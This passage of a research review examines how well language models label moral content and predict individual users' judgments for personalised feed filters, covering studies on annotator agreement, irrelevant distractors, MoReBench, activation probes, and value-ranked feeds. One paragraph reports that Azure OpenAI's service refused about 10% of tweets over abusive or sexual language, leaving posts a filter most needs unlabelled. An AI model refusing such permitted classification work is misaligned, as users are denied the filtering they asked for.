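If some texts have no clear label, models should disagree with people mostly on texts that people also disagree about with each other. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using 13 models and 14 labelling tasks from political science. The three authors each labelled 100 texts per task, following the same written instructions as the models and without discussing hard cases.

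Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected from how common each label is. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Unlike PABAK, it rises little when annotators agree that something rare is absent. In four of the tasks, people agreed on more than 85% of texts, yet alpha was below 0.45.

On the seven tasks where people agreed more with each other, their alpha averaged 0.61. Agreement between models and people on these tasks ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model. On the other seven tasks, the human average fell to 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

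For each text, the researchers then set aside one of the three people, checked whether the other two agreed, and compared each model's answer with that of the person set aside. On the seven more reliable tasks, models matched that person on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed, but on only 66% when they disagreed. When the other two disagree, the third person's answer is always the majority answer, so the models sided with the majority about two times in three. The models also disagreed with one another much more on these texts.

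A shared pattern of disagreement could come from shared mistakes as well as from unclear texts. The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions for one task, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed better with people, although two of the smallest got worse. So at least part of the earlier disagreement came from unclear instructions. Specialists still disagreed, however. On two tasks, they agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% where the models agreed least.

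This evidence is only suggestive for moral content. Just one of the 14 tasks, judging whether a text used moral rhetoric, concerned morality, and the human alpha for it was 0.46. The human coders had no training for the tasks, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. Models and humans may also find the same texts difficult but disagree about them in different ways. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites work in which the spread of models' labels only partly matched human disagreement and varied from model to model.

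Some evidence also suggests that models apply a looser standard than people do. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) gave models and five human annotators the same instructions for deciding whether a text moralises. The models labelled 59% of 150 texts as moralising. Researchers with more than a year on the project averaged 38%, and student assistants with a few months' experience labelled 23–24%. In the corpus's own labels, the figure was 49%. The more experienced annotators found more moralising, which fits the August study's claim that annotators tend to miss moral content. But the models exceeded the corpus's figure by about as much as the experienced researchers fell short of it.

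The error rates for individual foundations all come from models from 2025 or earlier. Nakamura and colleagues included models released in 2026, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but report each model's average agreement across many tasks. Kilov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on moral sensitivity, a different skill from labelling posts. Newer models may well miss less moral content and raise fewer false alarms, but better models cannot remove disagreements caused by the instructions.

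Some posts go unlabelled because the service running the model refuses to process them. In trials for the August study, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service refused about 10% of the tweets because of abusive or sexual language. A filter built on such a service would get no label for some of the posts that users most want hidden. The models in the main results refused less than 1% of the tweets.

The August study also used only English text. Cheng and Hale (2026), in *Beyond English*, tested several methods on Chinese. Language models worked reliably across the two languages, while machine translation and Chinese word lists often lost cultural information. But even the most advanced models could miss cultural nuances, and Cheng and Hale recommend that people check the labels.

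Models and annotators can also choose the same label for different reasons, so *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) asked both to explain their answers.

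## Do models respond to what matters morally or to irrelevant detail?

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* used 500 short moral cases, 100 from each of the five parts of an older test called ETHICS. Seven models and three people from a pool of five judged each case and gave reasons for their answers. In three of the parts, they chose their reasons from fixed lists, one of which included harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, agreed with the majority of the human judges in 88–89% of cases, but their reasons matched people's much less often.

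In one case, someone asks a driver whether they're supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the cases about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), whereas the three strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. Part of this difference may come from how people and models interpreted the options, which overlap because an excuse can describe a wrong and also be irrelevant.

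A filter can give the right label for the wrong reason and then fail on the next post. Suppose the user who asked for cruelty to be hidden objects to the hunting photograph because the killing was needless, while the model hides it because of the hunter's disrespectful grin. If the next photograph shows a hunter kneeling solemnly beside a stag, the user would still want it hidden, but the model's basis for hiding it would be gone. The study found a roughly similar difference. For everyday wrongs, respect made up 26% of the principles cited by the strongest models and 18% of those cited by people, who appealed more often to promises and truthfulness.

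People also disagreed with each other about the grounds for their judgements. Overlap was measured as the number of principles both judges chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. For everyday wrongs, it averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the strongest models. People therefore agreed with models only slightly less than they agreed with each other. The strongest models agreed with one another far more, so three of them would be a poor substitute for three human readers.

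The researchers do not treat the stated reasons as the causes of the answers. To find the causes, a researcher has to change the case and see whether the answer changes, as Haas and colleagues recommend.

### Tidy and cluttered stories

One way to test whether models respond to what matters morally is to add details that should make no difference. In 2025, Kilov and colleagues compared six models with members of the public, first on 12 stories from published datasets in which almost every sentence mattered. The answers covered which features of the story were morally relevant, how much each one mattered and why, what conclusion followed, and what further information would help. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any question, and four did better at picking out the relevant features.

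In a second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant features. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the public, and so did a group of professional philosophers.

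The differences were small. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score β. The chance that competitor *i* beats competitor *j* is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

With the public's score set at 0, Claude's score fell from 0.14 on the tidy stories to −0.35 on the cluttered ones. Its answers would therefore beat the public's about 53% of the time on the tidy stories and 41% on the cluttered ones, where DeepSeek's figure was 47%.

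The study does not isolate the effect of irrelevant detail, so other factors may explain part of that fall. The published stories may have been in the models' training data, and the second set also differed in wording and subject. The public's answers were better than typical because the researchers collected several for each story and kept the best. Raters may also have reacted to writing style. The study still gives good reason to distrust success on tidy cases.

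### Irrelevant stories with an emotional charge

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) kept the moral cases fixed and put an unrelated story before each one. They took the idea from experiments in which smells and background noise seemed to affect how helpful people were. Ten stories were pleasant, ten unpleasant and ten neutral. In one, a couple has a picnic; in another, a drunk stranger grabs someone's sleeve at a station. The stories had nothing to do with the question, unlike a user's emotional appeal, which may lead a model to take the user's side.

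In one test, the model chose between an action that followed a moral rule and an action that broke it, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers took the probability that the model gave to each answer and calculated

probability of the moral action = p(follows rule) / (p(follows rule) + p(breaks rule))

These are the averages for clear-cut cases:

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
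|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline finding, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama, a small model with three billion parameters. An unpleasant story lowered its figure by about 30 percentage points, but a neutral story lowered it by 20. So most of the drop came from the extra text, and only about nine points came from the unpleasant content. The effect of extra text is still a problem for anyone building a filter, because real posts appear alongside other text.

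GPT-4.1's figure fell by only one point, but its average chance of choosing the wrong action rose from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 80, which could matter for an agent that makes thousands of choices.

The other tests were closer to what a filter does, because the model judged other people's conduct. In one, models answered 500 short questions about whether an action was wrong. An unpleasant story raised Qwen's average probability of answering "wrong" from 12% to 33%. Shaw and colleagues treat GPT-4.1 as an exception because its answers did not follow the mood of the stories, but their detailed results show that the stories still affected it. A neutral story raised its probability of answering "wrong" from 29% to 35%, more than an unpleasant story did, and both rises were statistically significant. None of the three kinds of story significantly changed GPT-4.1's verdicts on 250 longer posts from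 a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Length may be part of the reason, since the average story was about 16 times as long as a short question but less than half as long as a Reddit post.

Some of the shifts may come from models misreading the task. The choice test began with a story about "you", introduced the case with the word "Later", and then asked what "you" would do. When the researchers let Qwen reason in writing, it treated an earlier story about a dirty roommate as a sign that the user might be in a bad mood. It was predicting what someone in that mood would do, which is a different mistake from thinking that a roommate's habits affect what is right. Written reasoning reduced the effect of the stories in clear-cut cases but did not remove it. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to that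 context.

### Stable lists of moral features

In 2026, Kilov and colleagues proposed MORPH-1K, a stability test that uses 1,000 short cases written by GPT-5.4. They gave it to eight recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested five kinds of added material: a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story from Shaw and colleagues' set, some irrelevant details, and an unrelated chat history. The number of features the models listed changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and added material.

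The finding that the lists kept their meaning rests on an embedding model, which converts a phrase into a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each feature *aᵢ* in one list, the researchers found the closest feature *bⱼ* in the other, and then averaged these best matches over the *n* features in the first list:

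similarity(A → B) = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

The researchers also ran the comparison in the other direction, from B to A. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. As a baseline for a bad score, the researchers compared lists from unrelated cases, which scored between 0.57 and 0.69 depending on the model. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller and older model, scored at or below this baseline in several conditions, so the measure can detect a severe failure.

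It could still miss a smaller one that mattered. In this invented example, a model lists three features of the hunting photograph, and after a distracting story it lists only two:

| Feature in the clean list | Closest feature in the later list | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The stag died in pain | The animal suffered | 0.92 |
| The man killed it for sport | The animal suffered | 0.66 |
| Hunting is a family tradition | The family has always hunted | 0.94 |

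The average is 0.84, well within the range of the real scores, even though the later list omits the fact that the man killed for sport, which would determine many users' judgment of the case. Matching in the other direction gives 0.93, because both remaining features have close matches. Kilov and colleagues accept that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral shifts. Zhu and Lazar, one of whom also worked on MORPH-1K, warn that cosine similarity is insensitive to moral content, and they had a second model check the matches. Comparing two lists from the same clean case would also help, since ordinary variation between answers may explain much of the gap between 0.85 and 1.

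MORPH-1K does not measure weights or verdicts, so a model's verdict could also change while its list stays the same. Suppose a model lists the stag's pain and the family tradition both times, but gives the pain 60% of the weight in the clean case and 40% after an unpleasant story. The similarity score would be 1, yet a filter that followed the heavier consideration would switch from hiding the photograph to showing it. The 2025 study did measure weights, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were significantly worse than the public at assigning them in cluttered stories.

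The results from MORPH-1K are therefore compatible with those of Shaw and colleagues. An irrelevant story might change a model's verdict without changing the considerations it lists. MORPH-1K also used much newer models and allowed them extensive reasoning. These models may well resist distraction better, but only a test of their verdicts could confirm it.

Researchers also have to decide which details are irrelevant, and their choices are sometimes debatable. In one MORPH-1K case, Anika wants to pay an agency to look after her ageing relatives, while her father wants the family to share the work. The added details include a ticking clock and Anika's job as a nurse. The clock is clearly irrelevant, but some people would say that a nurse has more to offer her relatives, or that she already does enough caring at work. Two experts checked 30 of the altered cases and almost always agreed that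 the additions were irrelevant. But if a model changed its list because Anika is a nurse, that would be only weak evidence of moral insensitivity.

### Scores against philosophers' lists

A stable list may still be a bad one, so Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, scored models' reasoning against 23,018 criteria written for 1,000 dilemmas by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. Some dilemmas called for advice to a person, and others required an AI system to act by itself. Each criterion had a weight, from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically damaging fault. The study used another model, GPT-oss-120b, to check which criteria each answer met.

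The score is the share of the total weight that an answer earns, and it earns the weight of a fault by avoiding it. In an invented case with three good points weighted 3, 2 and 1 and one fault weighted −2, an answer that makes the first two points but commits the fault would score

(3 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 63%

The main results are based on the models' written reasoning, or on summaries of it where companies did not release the full text. On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5%, but the average from its table is 48%.) Larger models often scored no better than smaller ones from the same company, and scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge did not predict the results. Chiu and colleagues concluded that recent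 gains in technical reasoning had not fully carried over to moral problems.

Zhu and Lazar attribute part of this poor result to how the models were tested. When models wrote lists of criteria instead of analyses, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of the philosophers' content, up from 71%, and GPT-5.4 covered 88%, up from 68%. The models also added more than twice as many distinct points as they missed, although many of the added points were about how to reason, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way. The philosophers' points that the models missed were more often about general duties or effects on someone's career.

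The wording of the criteria also lowered the scores. When a philosopher and a model had written criteria that made nearly the same point, the same answers met the philosopher's version 81% of the time and the model's version 89%. The philosophers' versions had extra requirements, such as explaining how a consideration affected the conclusion. MoReBench's instructions required general criteria, so Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite those that seemed too specific and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria and raised the average score from 70.9% to 89.3%.

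The rewritten test hardly distinguishes between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores 89.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.2%. Zhu and Lazar suggest that small models already have most of the relevant moral knowledge, but the new criteria may be too easy. The rewriting also removed some requirements that were worth testing. A filter has to recognise that a photograph shows hunting and work out what that implies for this user's objection to cruelty. The reanalysis shows that the original scores understated the models' knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that they can apply that knowledge well.

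Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, could name most of the considerations in a dilemma, but irrelevant text still affected its choices. In the reanalysis, its lists covered 81% of the philosophers' content. In Shaw and colleagues' test, an irrelevant and unpleasant story lowered its probability of choosing the moral action from 96% to 67%.

The original paper offers a little evidence on how well people would score. To check the scoring, specialists wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. Those meant to be high quality averaged 0.53 or 0.55 out of 1, depending on which conclusion they defended. With so few cases and a fixed length, these scores can't be used to rank people against models, but they do suggest that a good analysis can fall well short of full marks.

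### Moral concepts inside the models

Some researchers study a model's activations instead of its answers. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text while processing it. If a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, researchers can measure how far a text's activations lie along that direction.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For each moral foundation, they took the average activations for scenarios that involved it and subtracted the average for other scenarios:

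direction for care = average(care scenarios) − average(other scenarios)

They then gave the models comments from Trager and colleagues' Reddit corpus without the annotators' labels. The directions separated the comments in broadly the same way as the annotators had, and this pattern was already present before the models were trained to follow instructions.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined three smaller models using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Each probe learned to tell sentences about one moral foundation from similar neutral sentences. There were six probes because the study counted liberty as an additional foundation. The cosine between the probes' directions would be close to 1 if the models had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if the foundations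 were unrelated. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic, so the models represent the foundations as distinct but related.

It is less certain what the foundations have in common. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, and the non-moral comparison did not include a set of emotional sentences matched in the same way, so part of what the foundations share could be emotional charge. If so, an unpleasant but irrelevant story might activate some of the same internal features as a real wrong, which would fit the results for the smaller models in Shaw and colleagues' study. Reblitz-Richardson identified the experiment that could settle this but did not run it.

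A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use that information when it answers. Yu and colleagues came closer to testing use by adding a multiple of a foundation's direction to the activations while the model was working:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

Here α sets the strength of the push. The models' moral answers shifted in predictable ways, so these directions can influence what a model produces. The experiment does not establish how much they contribute when nobody intervenes, or whether they matter more than cues such as blood and the word "kill". It also does not show whether the directions distinguish an author's stance, since a direction for care might respond equally to the pig farm exposé and to a post whose author gloats over the same injuries. Researchers could test this by changing only the exposé's caption from angry to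 mocking, finding what changes inside the model, and then reversing that internal change to see whether the verdict changes back.

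## Can content be classified as one particular user would classify it?

A model can identify an author's stance correctly and still classify the content differently from how a particular user would. If it gives everyone the most common classification, it will be wrong for more people when they are more divided.

### Verdicts that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,618 real dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, the writer can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but has two children to think of. A model rewrote the posts so that other models would be less likely to recall the original threads. For each dilemma, the researchers kept all the commenters' verdicts, about 32 on average, instead of reducing them to one label.

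They then asked ten models for a verdict on each dilemma, as many times as people had given one, and compared the two sets of answers:

gap = | share of people answering "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that were "acceptable" |

The gap between the models' verdicts and people's averaged 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. Pooling the answers of all the models reduced it to 22. Models came close to the human verdicts where more than 90% of people agreed. Where people split about evenly, the gap was about 34 points for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict almost every time. In the preprint, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) add that this verdict was usually "acceptable". The two versions of the paper differ on which verdict commenters reached more often, so it is unclear whether the models were following the majority.

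Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority's verdict is off by 5 points when people split 95 to 5, but by 40 points when they split 60 to 40. So the larger gap shows that the models vary their answers too little, not necessarily that they judge hard cases badly.

The models' reasons also varied less than people's. The researchers sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common kinds made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs, though the two lists shared nine kinds. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some difference was to be expected, because dozens of commenters would probably draw on more values than one model answering the same question repeatedly.

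To widen the range, Russo and colleagues identified the values people tend to cite on each topic. For each answer, they told the model to judge by a few of these values, drawn at random. The gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. Drawing from the moral foundations instead brought no improvement, which suggests that those categories are too broad to distinguish one person's verdict from another's.

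This method reproduces the spread of opinion but not who holds which opinion. Suppose half of a filter's users find the hunting photograph cruel. A model that answers "cruel" at random half the time matches that split but gives each user the wrong verdict half the time. Telling the model to answer as someone of a certain age and gender did not help either, and with the GPT models it did worse than a plain prompt. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) reports a similar problem with an older model, Llama 2. The invented personas it was given did not correspond directly to individual annotators.

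### Predicting how one reader will see a post

Epstein and colleagues tried to predict how strongly particular people would say a post expresses each of the 19 Schwartz values, on a scale from 0 to 6. This is a narrower task than deciding whether to hide a post. The posts came from the X feeds of 281 Americans, who installed a browser extension that copied what they were shown. The researchers removed sexual, violent and incomprehensible posts and made sure the rarer values were represented. After training on posts with clear answers, 1,079 people rated 30 posts each. The final collection has 5,211 posts, typically with six raters each.

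The researchers compared ratings using Spearman's rank correlation. A person's 19 ratings of a post put the values in order, from the most to the least strongly expressed. The correlation is 1 if two people put them in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These are the averages across posts:

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
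|---|---|
| GPT-4o without adaptation | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o plus the person's answers to 25 questions | 0.334 |

People agreed with each other only slightly, and even less with the model before it was fine-tuned. The researchers fine-tuned it on the average ratings of the 600 posts on which people agreed most, out of 1,000 that each had many raters. The fine-tuned model agreed with individuals about as well as the average of eight or more other raters did. At this stage it gave the same answer for everyone, so it had learned how people in general read a post.

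The last row adds information specific to the user. To choose the 25 questions, the researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values, giving 570 ratings per person. They subtracted the average rating for each combination of post and value, leaving only the differences between people. They then used principal component analysis to find patterns in these differences, which are sets of ratings that tend to rise and fall together across people. The 25 strongest patterns accounted for 86% of the disagreement. The researchers turned the combination of post and value with the most weight in each pattern into a question.

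Some of the questions look odd as moral ones. For example, one is how far a post about "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects novelty, and another is how far it reflects pleasure. The researchers chose questions because people answered them differently, and did not try to cover every value.

To use the answers, the researchers trained a random forest for each value. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 500, each of which reaches its prediction through a series of simple tests. Each forest took the fine-tuned model's ratings of a post and a user's 25 answers, and predicted the rating that user would give. Suppose the fine-tuned model rates the post about invisible disabilities at 2 for humility. If a user's answers resemble those of people who saw more humility than average in other posts, the forest might raise the rating to 4.

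For most values, the fine-tuned model's rating was the most influential input, so the answers to the 25 questions mainly adjusted that general rating. The average adjustment was largest for humility, at 0.77 points, although none of the questions is about humility.

About three-quarters of the total improvement, from 0.165 to 0.334, came from learning how people in general read posts. Personal answers account for at most the remaining quarter. Some of that quarter may instead come from the forests, which learned from thousands of ratings and could correct general errors in the fine-tuned model. The test used new posts, but the training data could include the same people's ratings of other posts. A new user of a filter would have supplied only the 25 answers, so the result for new users could well be lower.

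### Why the scores are low, and what they are worth

Epstein and colleagues call rank correlation an extremely conservative measure. Most posts express few values, so most of the 19 ratings are 0, and a tiny difference can rearrange the order. These invented examples show the effect:

| First person's ratings | Second person's ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Equality 6, all others 0 | Equality 6, all others 0 | 1 |
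| Equality 6, all others 0 | Equality 6, humility 1, all others 0 | 0.73 |
| Equality 1, all others 0 | Humility 1, all others 0 | −0.06 |
| All 0 | All 0 | Undefined |

In the second row, a trace of humility lowers the score by more than a quarter. The people in the third row agree that the post expresses almost nothing, but their correlation is slightly negative. The people in the last row agree completely, but their correlation cannot be calculated, so the researchers had to leave such pairs out. The researchers therefore use the figures to compare methods, not as absolute measures of how well each one performs.

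They also report a simpler measure, the average distance from the consensus rating, which was 0.76 points for the fine-tuned model and 1.11 for individual people. But a model can score well on this measure without detecting anything. Few posts express personal security, for example. People's average rating for it was about 0.6 on posts chosen because they seemed to express it, and 0.2 on the rest. A program that always answered 0 would be off by perhaps 0.2 or 0.3 points on this value, while the fine-tuned model was off by 0.4. Similarly, a filter that never hides anything has high accuracy when few posts should be hidden.

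Agreeing with a user more than a random other person does is a low bar for a filter, even on a conservative measure. People read posts so differently that few would let a stranger choose which ones they see. A better benchmark would be how consistently people rate the same posts a month later. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement a better system could remove. The ratings also don't show what the user wants to see, since someone who sees a great deal of tradition in the hunting photograph may love it or hate it for that reason.

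For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value predicted whether they would find it in a post: power over others, wealth, achievement, independent thought, independent action, excitement, personal security and societal security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. An ambitious user might therefore both want more posts about achievement and think more posts are about it, and a filter would need to allow for both. None of the eight values concerns other people's welfare or the natural world, so the finding does not show that users who care more about others see more caring in posts.

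It may be hardest to predict how people with unusual opinions would classify content. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual ratings on 46 collections of annotated text. Predictions were worse for people who disagreed more with the other annotators, and were not significantly better for people who had supplied more ratings. The researchers did not ask language models to predict the ratings directly, because early trials were expensive and no more accurate. Some of the people who disagreed may have been careless, but if many held unusual views, a personal filter would work worst for people who are already poorly served by a standard one.

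### Feeds ranked by a user's values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that reorders a person's X feed. GPT-4o rates how strongly each post supports each of the 19 Schwartz values, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more), and the system multiplies and adds:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

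Here *w* is the user's weight for a value and *v* is the post's rating for it. Posts with the highest scores go to the top. The system uses the same ratings of a post for every user, so only the weights are personal. On 4,562 posts, GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 for an individual annotator. It did worse than individual annotators on the values of excitement, pleasure and achievement.

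The main test was whether people could recognise a feed ranked by one of their values. In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's usual order and one ranked by a single value that mattered to them. They correctly identified the re-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials. Guessing would be right half the time, so if people guessed whenever they could not tell, they recognised about 52% of the feeds. They were right about 90% of the time for caring but only 47% for avoiding upsetting other people, which is no better than chance.

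In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. The overall recognition rate fell to 63.4%, which by the same reasoning means that people really recognised their feeds in about 27% of trials. People who moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who moved several were right 61.5%. Moving still more sliders made no significant difference. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes have failed to recognise their feeds because they saw different values in the posts than GPT-4o did.

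People may recognise a feed without being satisfied with it, and the experiments did not measure how many posts were in the wrong place or whether people would choose the new order for everyday use. Thirteen other people tried all 19 sliders while thinking aloud. One could not predict how a slider would change the feed. Another cared about nature but turned that slider down because discussions of it on X tended to bring out the worst in people. Among the 47 people in the second experiment who had all the sliders, the correlation between personal values and slider settings averaged only 0.39.

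The scoring rule has a particular weakness for moral preferences, because a post's good qualities can make up for its bad ones. Suppose a user sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5 and power to −1. A hunting photograph with an affectionate caption about three generations of the family might get 3 for caring, 5 for tradition and 2 for power:

(1 × 3) + (0.5 × 5) − (1 × 2) = 3.5

The post would rank above one about a family recipe that got 4 for tradition and nothing else, which would score 2. There is no slider for cruelty to animals, and turning down tradition would also lower the recipe post's ranking.

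*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in feeds that users described in words. When a model judged everything at once, posts that a user had ruled out could still score well for their other qualities. The paper's system therefore removes unsuitable posts before ranking the rest, which is safer for someone who never wants to see a dead animal.

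### Filters written in plain language

Users who describe what they want in writing may not think of everything that matters. Popowski and colleagues had 400 people describe a feed they would like. Half of them then answered questions from a model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. A request for unbiased news, for instance, became a detailed set of rules about sources, tone and speculation. Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview and 29% preferred the one based on their first description. The other half received written advice on what to consider and tried again alone. Their preferences split almost evenly between the feeds from their first and second attempts.

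Many gaps become obvious only when the filter makes a mistake. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) lets users correct a filter as they go. The filter has a general description, rules for what to catch and what to leave alone, and four examples. A model classifies each comment five times, with the comments in a different order each time, and the system uses the majority answer. If the five answers differ, the comment is probably a borderline case. The system asks the user to label 20 comments, mostly ones where the answers differed, and revises the filter to fit the labels.

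Later, the user can choose a mistake and explain what was wrong, or review groups of similar mistakes. The model then proposes changes, each of which adds or edits a rule, and estimates how many mistakes each change would fix or cause. If the farm exposé had been hidden, the user could explain that they welcome reports condemning cruelty, and then approve a rule that allows them.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 16 students, who each built a filter for either political hate speech or comments about food and culture. Each student also labelled 100 other comments, and their filter was tested against those labels. For comparison, an automatic method revised the same starting filter using only the student's earlier labels.

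| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 57% | 71% | 51% |
| After three rounds of the user's corrections | 64% | 72% | 60% |
| After three rounds of automatic revision | 63% | 73% | 60% |

This section omits the published F1 scores because they cannot be right. The corrected filter's published F1 score is 0.756, but an F1 score cannot exceed the average of precision and recall, which is 0.658 here.

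The user's corrections helped, but the final filter still missed 40% of the comments the user wanted to catch. Together, the averages imply that it also caught about 31% of the comments the user wanted left alone. In a feed of 1,000 posts with 100 unwanted ones, a filter with these error rates would catch 60 of the unwanted posts and wrongly hide about 280 others. The number wrongly hidden would probably be lower in practice, because the researchers chose comments so that about half would seem relevant, and an ordinary feed contains more posts that are easy to rule out. Newer models might also do better than the older GPT-4 model used in the working version of the system.

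All 16 students preferred making their own corrections over automatic revision, and they rated the resulting filter as more accurate even though the two filters scored almost the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that the students may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, or may have been swayed by a few memorable cases or by their own effort. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a filter classifies content as that user would.

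The researchers also built the method into a tool called Puffin, which ten YouTube creators used for three weeks to sort the comments on their videos. The creators made 41 filters, 23 for unwanted comments and 18 for interesting ones, such as ideas for new videos. They generally found the filters easy to make and understand, and six wanted to keep using the tool. The researchers did not measure accuracy, but the creators reported errors from missing context. Puffin processed the comments without the videos, so it could not identify which comments were off topic. One creator wanted to filter only insults aimed at her, but her filter caught two commenters insulting each other. A filter for animal cruelty could also fail for lack of context if it processed the caption "finally got him" without the image of the stag.

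Clearer rules would not have fixed these errors, because the filter lacked the information it needed to apply them. Neumann and Turk (2026) argue more broadly, in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, that written rules alone cannot fully control how a model behaves when prompted to moderate content. Cost also limited Puffin, which took about $20–30 per creator each week to run and at first loaded only a creator's latest 1,000 comments.

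The user's judgement can also change while the filter is learning it. One of the students changed some labels after deciding that certain comments should not have been caught. A creator who covers natural disasters thought he knew which comments he wanted to catch, but when he had to label examples, he realised that his preferences were not clearly formed.

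## Can models infer moral preferences a user has not stated?

Most people will never label examples for a filter or write rules for it, so a model has to infer their preferences from other evidence, such as their survey answers, past decisions, comments, clicks or chats. To find out whether a model has learned anything about a particular person, researchers need to compare its predictions with a simple guess at what most people would say, which has been hard to outperform in several tests.

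### Survey answers

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, ethics, politics and trust. They turned the survey's answers into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". They gave a model up to 200 statements that one person had chosen and had it predict the person's choices on 39 other questions. They ran this test for 800 people, with three different sets of 39 questions.

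| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, given only demographic details | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, given 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on other people's answers | 73.6% |
| The most common answer among the most similar people | 73.7% |

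The 200 statements improved GPT-4o's accuracy by almost nine percentage points, but a program that predicted the world's most common answer for everyone did slightly better. The best method found the respondents who shared the most answers with the person and took a majority vote among them. It could search the answers of more than 90,000 people, which few filters could do.

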